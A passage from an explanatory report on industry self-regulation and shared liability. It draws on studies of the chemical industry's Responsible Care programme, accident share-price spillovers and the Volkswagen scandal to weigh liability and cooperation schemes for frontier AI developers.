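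A harder problem is *adverse selection*, which occurs when a scheme attracts the members it least wants. For example, a health insurer that charges everybody the same price will attract sick people. The legal protection that comes with joining a safety programme is worth most to companies that expect to be sued. Lenox reports that a few large, cleaner firms joined Responsible Care, but that dirtier firms were generally more likely to join. Small, clean firms had a reason to stay out, since membership might link them with worse performers.

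Lenox divides firms into four groups. Leaders, such as Dow and DuPont, join the programme and improve. Laggards join for the legal protection but don't improve. Free riders, mostly small firms or firms with little chemical production, neither join nor improve. Loners improve without joining. The leaders sustain the programme, but the laggards make membership a less convincing sign of safety.

Lenox thinks the best remedy for laggards is to check members and expel those that don't comply. He and Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Lenox rightly calls this explanation speculative, since it rests on only four programmes. Expulsion does nothing about free riders, who never joined. Governments could reward members with quicker permits,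 lower fines or preference in public contracts, but Lenox warns that these rewards would also attract laggards unless the programme can keep them out.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify frontier developers that choose to take part. As a reward, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The developers most worried about misuse would have the most to gain from signing up, so the scheme would depend on certifiers being willing to refuse or expel them.

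### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a shared financial penalty because an AI company could cause far more damage than it could pay for. For comparison, Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lawyers call a company that can't pay its damages "judgment-proof". Harm beyond the point of bankruptcy costs such a company nothing, so it has no financial reason to guard against the worst outcomes, and victims go without compensation.

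Under Friedman's plan, the other frontier developers would pay whatever the responsible company could not. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty funds, through which American insurers cover the claims of insolvent insurers. American nuclear operators also share the cost of a large accident through a pool. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it would pay until it had nothing left, and the other developers would divide the remaining $300 billion. A formula would set each developer's share based on its risk, using measures such as computing power, number of model parameters and revenue from AI. Friedman compares this to the US deposit insurer charging riskier banks more.

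This avoids much of the moral hazard of a shared halt. A developer that causes a disaster still loses everything it has, even if a rival has already caused one, so it has reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker for a developer that has just paid for a rival's catastrophe. If it was worth $200 billion and paid $150 billion of the damages, it has only $50 billion left to lose from a disaster of its own.

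Friedman admits that it may be unwise to wait until the responsible company is bankrupt. That company might be close to an important safety discovery, and a less careful competitor might buy its staff and technology. The other developers could start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company can afford, or when an official decides. To limit the moral hazard this would bring back, he suggests treating the payments as loans to the company and denying it government grants. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, since the public bears the cost when a company can't pay. Under his plan the cost would fall on competitors, who could do something about it.

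The formula for the shares is a weak point. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but computing power, parameters and revenue mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same as before unless the formula also included a measure of how careful each developer was.

Friedman also says that his plan depends on courts holding developers liable. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers lawsuits inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some ways harmful, and calls for government or neutral experts to assess the risks before anything goes wrong. Legislators could make such lawsuits easier to win. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on developers for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness (Tsalidis (2026),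 *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*). Another of its bills, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would allow courts to hold several companies in one supply chain responsible for the same harm, such as a developer and a business that builds on its model. Neither bill gives developers a reason to watch their competitors.

### Whether rivals can see a failure, and would report it

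Friedman expects developers to respond to shared liability by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, sharing tools for controlling AI systems, and perhaps setting up a mutual insurer like those that large American law firms own. He thinks antitrust law would allow such agreements, but he would add an explicit exemption to be safe. A mutual insurer could give basic cover to companies that meet minimum standards and more to those that go further.

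These incentives depend on what competitors can find out about each other. They have the expertise to test each other's released models, but much of the danger may lie in systems that a company uses internally or in tests that it skipped. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to check their claims. Members of a borrowing group can see whether a neighbour's shop is open, but a frontier developer may have no comparable way to tell whether a rival is neglecting safety, and so would be penalised for the rival's failures without being able to prevent them.

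A shared halt gives companies a reason to prevent failures, but it may also discourage them from reporting a competitor's failure. Suppose a company learns that a rival's model has failed a safety test and that no one else knows. If the penalty applies only to the rival, the company can report the failure and win the rival's customers. If the penalty is a halt for everyone, reporting costs the company $60 million in the earlier example. Regulators could reduce this problem by shortening the halt for a company that reports, or by having an independent tester decide whether the trigger has been met. Friedman's plan is less vulnerable to it, because a disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer is hard to hide.

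A group penalty can sometimes discourage a cover-up. *Deterrence of Orchestrated Cheating* (Leshem and Wickelgren, 2023), inspired by Russia's state-run doping programme, models a leader who can make cheating harder to detect. In the model, punishing the whole team once enough athletes are caught can deter the leader from organising the cover-up. This depends on having a leader who controls the cover-up and cares about the whole team. Rival AI developers have no such leader, though a trade association that coordinated its members' disclosures might come close.

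### When AI developers would cooperate

A shared penalty works best if companies trust each other to be careful, since each one's effort is worth more when the others make an effort too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when AI companies could be expected to reach that point. By cooperating they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety while continuing to compete on everything else. Write *t* for a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both cut corners. It should cooperate if

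$$ta+(1-t)b > tc+(1-t)d$$

Askell and colleagues conclude from this that cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other (a high *t*), when they gain a lot if they all cooperate (*a*), when a company loses little by cooperating alone (*b*) and gains little by exploiting the others (*c*), and when everyone suffers if nobody cooperates (*d*).

Compared with no penalty, a shared halt leaves every company worse off if none is careful, and it reduces what a company gains by cutting corners. Both effects favour cooperation. But a shared halt also hurts careful companies, because it halts them too when a careless rival fails. In the earlier example, where the safety programme cost $10 million, a company facing a shared halt would buy the programme only if it were at least 64% confident that all four rivals would too, assuming that either all or none of them would. Under a firm-specific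 halt, it would buy the programme whatever it expected its rivals to do.

Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, since cutting corners could decide who comes first. It is also harder when some companies underestimate the danger, because more cautious ones will expect them to cheat. Gains and losses of trust can both reinforce themselves, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to protect trust. If one company could suddenly pull far ahead, the threat of later retaliation would matter less, as in a game played only once.

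Companies can try to signal good faith, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI first. Friedman, writing in 2025, cites evidence of much less trust. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Friedman treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company races because it expects the others to. His plan would meet the last of Askell and colleagues' five conditions by worsening the outcome for all developers if one of them caused a catastrophe, but it wouldn't by itself let them see whether their rivals were keeping their word.

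Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming companies fully understand what the others are doing and always choose deliberately whether to cooperate. A company might neglect safety because it misjudged the danger, and a rival might not be able to tell that from cheating. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

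## Share-price studies of chemical accidents

When one company has an accident, investors may also sell shares in its competitors, so the whole industry can lose market value even if no regulator acts. Researchers can measure these losses because share prices are public and change within minutes of the news. The chemical industry suits such research well because it has frequent accidents, one disaster (Bhopal) that changed how people saw all the later ones, and a self-regulation programme with a known starting date.

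### How an event study works

An *event study* estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher first works out how the company's shares normally behave. Barnett and King did this by comparing each company's daily returns with the whole market's over the 254 trading days before an accident, which is about a year. The comparison gives two numbers for each company: *a*, its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and *b*, how strongly its shares respond when the market does. The abnormal return on day *t* is then

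$$AR_t = R_t-(a+b\,R_{m,t})$$

where $R_t$ is the company's actual return and $R_{m,t}$ is the market's.

Suppose a company's shares usually gain 0.02% on a day when the market is flat, and move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. On the day of an accident the market rises 0.5%, so we would expect the shares to rise 0.62%. They fall 0.40% instead, and the difference, −1.02%, is the abnormal return. If the abnormal returns on the next four days are −0.38%, +0.10%, −0.20% and +0.10%, the total over the five days, called the *cumulative abnormal return*, is −1.40%.

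A researcher has to decide how many days of share-price changes to count after an accident. Its severity can take days to emerge, as it did at Bhopal, but over a longer period more unrelated news affects the price. Barnett and King chose five days because most of the effect had usually appeared by then. One advantage of studying accidents rather than events such as mergers is that managers cannot time accidents to coincide with good news.

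The effect of a single accident on a company's share price is hard to measure, because share prices also move for other reasons. Averaging over many accidents cancels out much of this noise, though it does not show why investors sold. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The companies responsible lost 1.3% of their market value on average over two days. About three-quarters of them lost value, but only ten accidents were followed by a fall too large to attribute to ordinary fluctuation.

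### Ninety-two accidents and their neighbours

Barnett and King searched newspapers and wire services for chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 candidates, including chlorine burns in swimming pools and ammonia spills in restaurants. They could establish the date, place, severity and responsible company in 123 cases. They then dropped 15 accidents that hurt nobody, because these did not move even the responsible company's shares, and another 15 that coincided with other news about the company. They also excluded Bhopal as too extreme, which left 92 accidents. The sample contained 735 companies with chemical operations. Pairing each accident with the other companies trading at the time produced 30,751 observations, or about 330 companies per accident.

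The companies at fault lost an average of 1.01% of their value over the five days. After Barnett and King allowed for severity, an accident with a typical number of injuries (about 3.5) cost the responsible company 1.4% of its value, and an employee's death cost it another 2.6 percentage points. Larger companies lost a smaller percentage.

To measure spillover, Barnett and King looked at companies that owned a plant in the same narrow line of business as the plant where the accident happened. In their simplest model, a typical accident lowered such a company's share price by 0.15%, and a worker's death lowered it by a further 0.83 percentage points. When they divided the accidents into three periods, the effect differed greatly between them.

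| Period | Share of observations | Implied number of accidents | Typical loss for others in the same line of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, up to Bhopal | 4% | 3 or 4 | 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 17% | about 16 | 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | 79% | about 73 | close to zero |

In the late 1980s, an accident at another company's plant cost a company almost as large a percentage of its market value as companies lost on average from their own accidents across the full two decades. A company worth $10 billion would have lost about $110 million.

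The pattern held when Barnett and King allowed for fixed differences between companies and between the lines of business where accidents happened. To test whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, they also added the time since the disaster to the model and found that it had no significant effect.

### Why the spillover shrank

Responsible Care could have reduced spillover in several ways, each with a different effect on share prices. If investors had treated membership as a mark of quality, members would have lost less than non-members when another company had an accident. Members instead lost slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the programme had worked through lobbying or industry-wide advertising, accidents at non-members should also have become less damaging to other companies' share prices, and Barnett and King found no significant evidence of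 that either.

Accidents at members of the trade association became less damaging to other chemical companies after the programme began. In a model that allows for conditions in each year, before the programme a member's accident lowered other companies' share prices by 1.16 points more than a non-member's did. Afterwards it lowered them by about 0.27 points less, so the two kinds of accident were about equally damaging.

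Barnett and King attribute this to reassurance. Members gave thousands of plant tours under the programme's code on informing neighbours. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, although he still expected accidents. The association also improved its emergency centre, which connects firefighters and other responders with chemical experts. If people already understand roughly how dangerous a plant is, an accident there gives them less reason to think worse of other plants. Barnett and King cite research on risk perception that supports this. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can look like a warning of catastrophe. AI is closer to the unfamiliar technology than to trains.

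This explanation fits the prices, but Barnett and King did not measure how much any company told the public. The best independent support comes from a study of the Bhopal leak, *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994). Shares in other chemical companies fell significantly after the leak, but they fell less for companies whose earlier financial reports had contained more about the environment. No programme existed in the United States at the time, so membership cannot account for the difference. But companies that disclosed more may also have been better run, and investors may have been responding to that.

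Most of the benefit went to non-members. Barnett and King's averages imply that from 1990 members were responsible for about 72% of the accidents but made up only about 15% of the companies exposed to another company's accident. A non-member therefore got the same protection as a member and paid nothing for it. Barnett and King leave open why companies joined anyway. They mention a suggestion that large members could press their suppliers to join, because chemical companies buy heavily from each other, but the evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

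### How much the prices can prove

The claim that spillover rose after Bhopal is weaker than the claim that it fell under Responsible Care. The Bhopal claim rests on a comparison with three or four earlier accidents, and one unusual case among them could have changed the result. Matching about 330 companies with each accident does not solve this problem, because chemical shares tend to rise and fall together. The 330 reactions to one explosion are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to 330.

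The finding about members' accidents is more reliable because it compares accidents at members and non-members and still holds with the year-by-year controls. A government database of toxic releases, which began collecting reports in 1987, also gave investors more information about chemical plants in those years. That might explain some of the general decline in spillover, but it would not easily explain why members' accidents in particular became less costly to other firms.

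Barnett and King's models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in abnormal returns. This is normal for a study of one kind of news, since most of what moves a share price in a given week has nothing to do with chemical accidents, but it makes the models useless for predicting how a particular company will fare. Because the effects are so small, Barnett and King take no position on whether these effects led companies to create the programme. They think fear of another very large accident mattered more.

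A more basic limit of these studies is that share prices reflect expected earnings, which can rise without a company becoming safer. Plant-level studies found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than non-members, even as the share-price spillover from their accidents disappeared. Union Carbide's rebound after Bhopal was not evidence of improved safety either. Its shares fell steeply, but Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman found that they began to recover within 90 trading days, largely because the company was undervalued.

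Share prices can even move in the opposite direction from safety. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* that after high-profile environmental lawsuits, other companies in the industry released fewer chemicals and disclosed more about pollution. Their financial performance also declined, especially at the companies that cut releases most, probably because cleaner production cost money. An investor who sold a rival's shares after such a lawsuit might have correctly predicted that the rival would spend more on pollution control. Similarly, part of the improvement in share prices after 1990 may reflect investors' relief that expensive new rules had become less likely.

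### Investors who look at the chemical

Barnett and King sorted companies by line of business, which is only a rough guide to how comparable they are. Two companies can sell the same product but make it differently, while companies in unrelated trades may store the same toxic chemical. In *Toward an Input-Based Perspective on Categorization*, Diestre and Rajagopalan (2014) tested whether investors take shared chemicals into account. They studied 78 industrial accidents involving a toxic chemical and tracked the shares of 270 manufacturers that were not responsible. Shares in other companies that used the chemical fell, and they fell further the more of it a company used.

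Some of the other results suggest that investors were judging more than physical danger. Losses were larger when regulators had already imposed sanctions on the chemical. Investors may have expected the accident to bring tighter limits, which would hurt careful and careless users alike. Losses were also larger for companies near the one that had the accident. Neighbours may answer to the same officials and worried residents, though being nearby does not make a storage tank more likely to leak. Companies whose overall mix of chemicals was similar to that company's also lost more, which is easier to justify because they probably share some processes with it. Losses were smaller where an association already existed for the chemical.

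Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), who study corporate misconduct, argue instead that investors generalise from one company to others mainly by industry. The two accounts are compatible if investors use whatever information they have. News reports on a chemical leak usually name the chemical, and investors can often find out which other companies use it. When a company has misled the public, investors have no comparable clue to which others have done the same, so they judge by industry.

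Officials could follow the investors' approach and, after an accident with a particular chemical, issue an order that covers every company using it. The order would apply to companies outside the industry that carry the same risk, but not to competitors that don't use the chemical. After the Wuhan outage, the equivalent would have been to restrict every operator whose cars had the same fault, whatever its size or record.

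### German cars after the Volkswagen scandal

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied how this affected the other German carmakers, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. They looked at buyers instead of investors, so their study shows whether customers leave, while share prices reflect only what investors expect customers to do.

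The study combined two methods. One, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in a group's sales after an event with the change over the same period in a group that the event should not have affected. This removes the effect of anything that hit all carmakers alike, such as a change in fuel prices. The other method uses purchase data to estimate how much buyers value each car. After the scandal, buyers valued the other German companies' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and those companies' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without it.

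The estimate depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of the paper by Bachmann and colleagues put the loss in American sales at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold roughly 700,000 cars a year in the United States at the time, so the loss was about 15% if the figure covers one year. Both estimates are much larger than the spillovers from chemical accidents, though a fall in one country's sales is not directly comparable to a fall in a global company's share price.

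The earlier version also separated three effects on the sales of other German carmakers. Damage to reputation caused most of the lost sales, and a general move away from diesel added to the loss. Customers who switched from Volkswagen to another German car made up for part of it. A rival can therefore gain some customers from a scandal and still sell fewer cars overall.

Suspicion of the other German carmakers had some basis in one case. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that its own diesels had used undisclosed software to cheat on emissions. Buyers in 2015 could not have known about this, and most had no way to check. Their reaction resembles the inference in the robotaxi example, but they also applied it to petrol cars, about which diesel cheating reveals little.

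### When rivals gain

A competitor's failure can also be good for business, because its customers need another supplier. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, measured how bankruptcy announcements affected the bankrupt company's competitors. On average, an announcement reduced competitors' combined value by 1%. The loss was larger in heavily indebted industries and in those where the bankrupt company's shares had usually moved in step with its competitors', which suggests that the companies faced the same problems. In industries with few companies and little debt, competitors gained.

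Those conditions make sense. If an industry has only a few companies, each survivor can expect a substantial share of the customers who need a new supplier. Survivors with low debt can afford to expand and are less likely to be endangered by bad news about the industry. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so this evidence suggests that rivals would be more likely to gain from one developer's failure, though that could change if developers borrow heavily.

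Bankruptcy is a much greater shock than an accident. Jindal and Slotegraaf (2024) collected earlier estimates and report that a bankrupt company's shares fall by more than 20% on average, compared with 1% or less after a product recall, deceptive advertising or a data breach. Competitors in Lang and Stulz's study therefore lost about a twentieth as much, in percentage terms, as the bankrupt company. After chemical accidents in the late 1980s, by contrast, companies in the same line of business lost almost as much as a company at fault typically did. Investors can often trace a bankruptcy to one company's finances, and it removes or weakens a competitor. An explosion usually leaves the company in business, so its rivals have fewer customers to win, and it may bring new rules for all of them.

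Severity also affects whether competitors gain or lose, according to *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?* by Brown, Corbet and colleagues. They examined 60 accidents at American companies between 2000 and 2013 and 580 of the companies' closest competitors. When an accident killed or injured fewer than ten people, competitors' shares were 0.8% above their expected level 30 days later. They were 1.2% below it when the toll was between 10 and 99, and 5% below when it was 100 or more. Brown and colleagues think that after a small accident, the effect of customers switching to competitors outweighs the fear of stricter rules, and that the reverse is true after a large one. This could help explain why Barnett and King found almost no average spillover in the 1990s, since small gains from minor accidents would offset losses from serious ones.

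The exact sizes are not very reliable, partly because only two accidents fall into the worst category. The paper also reports an average gain of 2.3% for all competitors, which is higher than the figure for any of the three groups that make up the total, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The general direction is easier to believe, because Barnett and King also found that accidents with deaths or more injuries did more harm to other companies.

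## Plant-level studies of the chemical industry's self-regulation

After 1990, accidents at one chemical company largely stopped lowering the share prices of others. Share prices cannot show whether plants became cleaner or safer, so researchers have used two sets of government records. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the years the researchers studied, employers also had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when an accident killed a worker or hospitalized several.

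### What members had to do, and who checked

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. They covered relations with neighbours, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, and how customers handled the products. As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the codes specified practices rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

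Each year, member companies assessed their own progress and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the trade association. The association said it would expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash, some firms reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

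In the mid-1990s the association also began to offer optional outside reviews. A consultant assembled a team of chemical industry managers and local residents, who checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half of the members had gone through a review by mid-2000.

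*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a cruder test by campaigners. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

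Member manufacturers were stricter with their distributors than with each other. The codes required manufacturers to check the firms that stored and delivered their chemicals, and a manufacturer could stop using a bad one. The distributors' own association responded with a tougher programme that required outside audits. The association ended three memberships in 1995, and later ended nine more when companies refused on-site audits.

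In June 2002 the manufacturers' association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. By then, according to Li and colleagues, government rules had caught up with the programme's requirements, and some companies were trying to set themselves apart from it. The new rule took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass a first audit and must renew their certificates every three years.

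### Emissions at 3,600 plants

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, before any of this tightening. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To measure pollution, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A simple total in pounds would have been misleading, because the EPA's list ranges from food colouring to phosgene, a chemical weapon.

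Large plants also release more than small ones, and makers of synthetic fibres release more than makers of industrial gases. For each line of business in each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with *s* employees would normally release:

$$E^* = \alpha+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 s^2$$

They then compared this with the plant's actual releases. If plants with 200 workers in one industry typically release 50 weighted pounds, and one of them releases 80, that plant is dirtier than is typical for its size and industry. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

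Companies were more likely to be members in 1990 if they were large, if chemicals made up more of their business, or if business students recognised their names or brands. They were also more likely to be members if their plants were dirtier than similar plants, or if they worked in dirtier lines of business.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

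The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it reduced the industry's emissions partly by making non-members look bad.

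Some of this could have a more innocent explanation. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. They would then have had fewer cheap reductions left to make, so their slower progress would not be a sign of neglect.

### Allowing for who chose to join

Comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction, because companies chose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it was if the companies that joined found pollution hardest to cut, and better if they were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this criticism in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and try to correct for it.

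Their correction needs an *instrument*, something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect how much a particular plant pollutes. They used the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is probably due to membership. This assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. For companies with a single plant, they used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

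The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, and its pollution per unit of activity by 15.1%, relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Members' pollution could still have fallen over time, because pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. At that rate, the estimate implies that membership set a plant's pollution reduction back by nearly four years.

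The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of their study, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average difference on most measures, and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of their tests. They also found that the programme had made a small group of plants cleaner and a much larger group dirtier. But neither version shows an average improvement, and neither do King and Lenox's results, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the early programme did not reduce its members' toxic releases.

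King and Lenox suggested how membership could make a company perform worse. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code hides those differences behind what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A poor performer that joins looks much like the other members, so it faces less pressure and can spend less on cleaning up.

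### Accidents

Restrictions on a whole industry follow accidents rather than routine pollution, and on accidents the same two researchers found a much more favourable result. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, matched OSHA's accident reports to 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership reduced serious accidents by 69%.

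In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that, in the raw figures, 1.59% of members' plants had a serious accident in an average year, compared with 1.12% of other plants. The programme's apparent success therefore depends on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had if they had not joined.

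The instrument this time was the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required plants to control. A company with a high share had to cut these releases anyway, so the programme's pollution code cost it little extra and it could join for the good publicity. Equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does not stop a tank from overheating or a worker from falling, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

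| Accidents a year per 100 members' plants | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

These estimates cannot all be right. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first (212 out of 304), so they cannot have been more frequent. The first row also implies that members' plants would have been nearly four times as dangerous as other companies' plants if they had stayed out of the programme, which is hard to believe even of an industry's dirtier firms. The reductions in the first two rows are statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

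Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, which matches each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme. It gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, a little under a third of the raw accident rate, which would still save about $180 million a year. This estimate is more plausible than 69%, although matching cannot account for differences between companies that the data do not record.

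Membership could well have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that accidents expose a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and that closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents. The programme encouraged that attention, since chief executives had to sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers have reasons to care about safety too. Cutting pollution, however, often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals concerned, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

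The effect on accidents may not have lasted. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. They used the same instrument but expected it to have the opposite effect on membership, reasoning that companies with a high share of hazardous pollutants would want to avoid the extra cost of joining. This disagreement about why the instrument should work makes the results that depend on it less trustworthy.

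### Why companies stayed

Non-members benefited from the calmer public mood without contributing to the programme, so it is odd that it survived. Lenox tested two explanations in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), using ten years of data on chemical companies. Companies might have stayed for benefits only members received, or to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second explanation.

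A large company may stay in the programme purely out of self-interest. Suppose the programme saves the industry $500 million a year and membership costs each company $10 million. A company with a tenth of the industry gets $50 million of the benefit, so it should stay if it thinks the programme would collapse without it. A company with 1% of the industry gets only $5 million, so it does better outside. The programme can then last as long as a few large companies each believe it depends on them.

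By this reasoning, the large companies need the programme to keep the public and legislators calm, and they will go on paying for it even if it does so without improving the plants.

### Reassurance without cleaner plants

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox compare the industry with a fishing community. The community can save its fishery only by catching fewer fish, but a trade association can try to protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

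The evidence about emissions suggests that this is roughly what happened. Collective self-regulation can therefore weaken the pressure for restrictions without lowering the risk that led people to ask for them. It may also weaken one of the industry's own motives for care. While investors punished companies for each other's accidents, every company had a good reason to worry about how its competitors ran their plants. That reason became much weaker once investors stopped reacting.

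Barnett and King think that critics have judged programmes such as Responsible Care by the wrong standard. In their view, the programme's purpose may have been to communicate with the public, which it did well. Reassurance has some value if people's fears are exaggerated, as they may have been after Bhopal, and it would be fully justified if accidents really did become rarer. But in the 1990s neighbours and investors could not tell whether the programme was reducing accidents, and economists still disagree about whether it did.

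In the programme's defence, Nash points out that King and Lenox measured only toxic releases, while the programme covered much else. Researchers who interviewed 16 mid-sized members in 1995 found that all had begun auditing the firms that carried their chemicals, and nearly all had involved more of their employees in local community relations. A handful had dropped distributors that fell short. These are real changes, although the evidence for them is what a small number of companies told interviewers.

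King later took a more favourable view. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a way of disciplining members. He cites newer research, published in 2005, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. Certification became compulsory that same year, so the research could not have measured its effects.

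### After certification became compulsory

Two later studies do test certification by comparing how members' and non-members' plants changed after 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect.

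The accident result is weaker than the emissions result because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study had a larger sample but still contained only 150 of them in 16 years, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Li and colleagues also had to guess which companies were members between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused repeated requests for its membership records. Emissions data are much more plentiful, so the lack of an effect on emissions is harder to explain away.

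One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the independent auditors certify a company's management practices, not its chemical releases, which are what outsiders care about. A company can have every required procedure in place, pass its audit and go on releasing as much as before.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can find out how each company is performing and have no stake in the answer. For American nuclear operators, a government regulator filled that role. The chemical industry at least had the EPA's records, and without them nobody could have discovered that members were doing no better than other companies. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. That is probably true of frontier AI for now, because many developers disclose so little.

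## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

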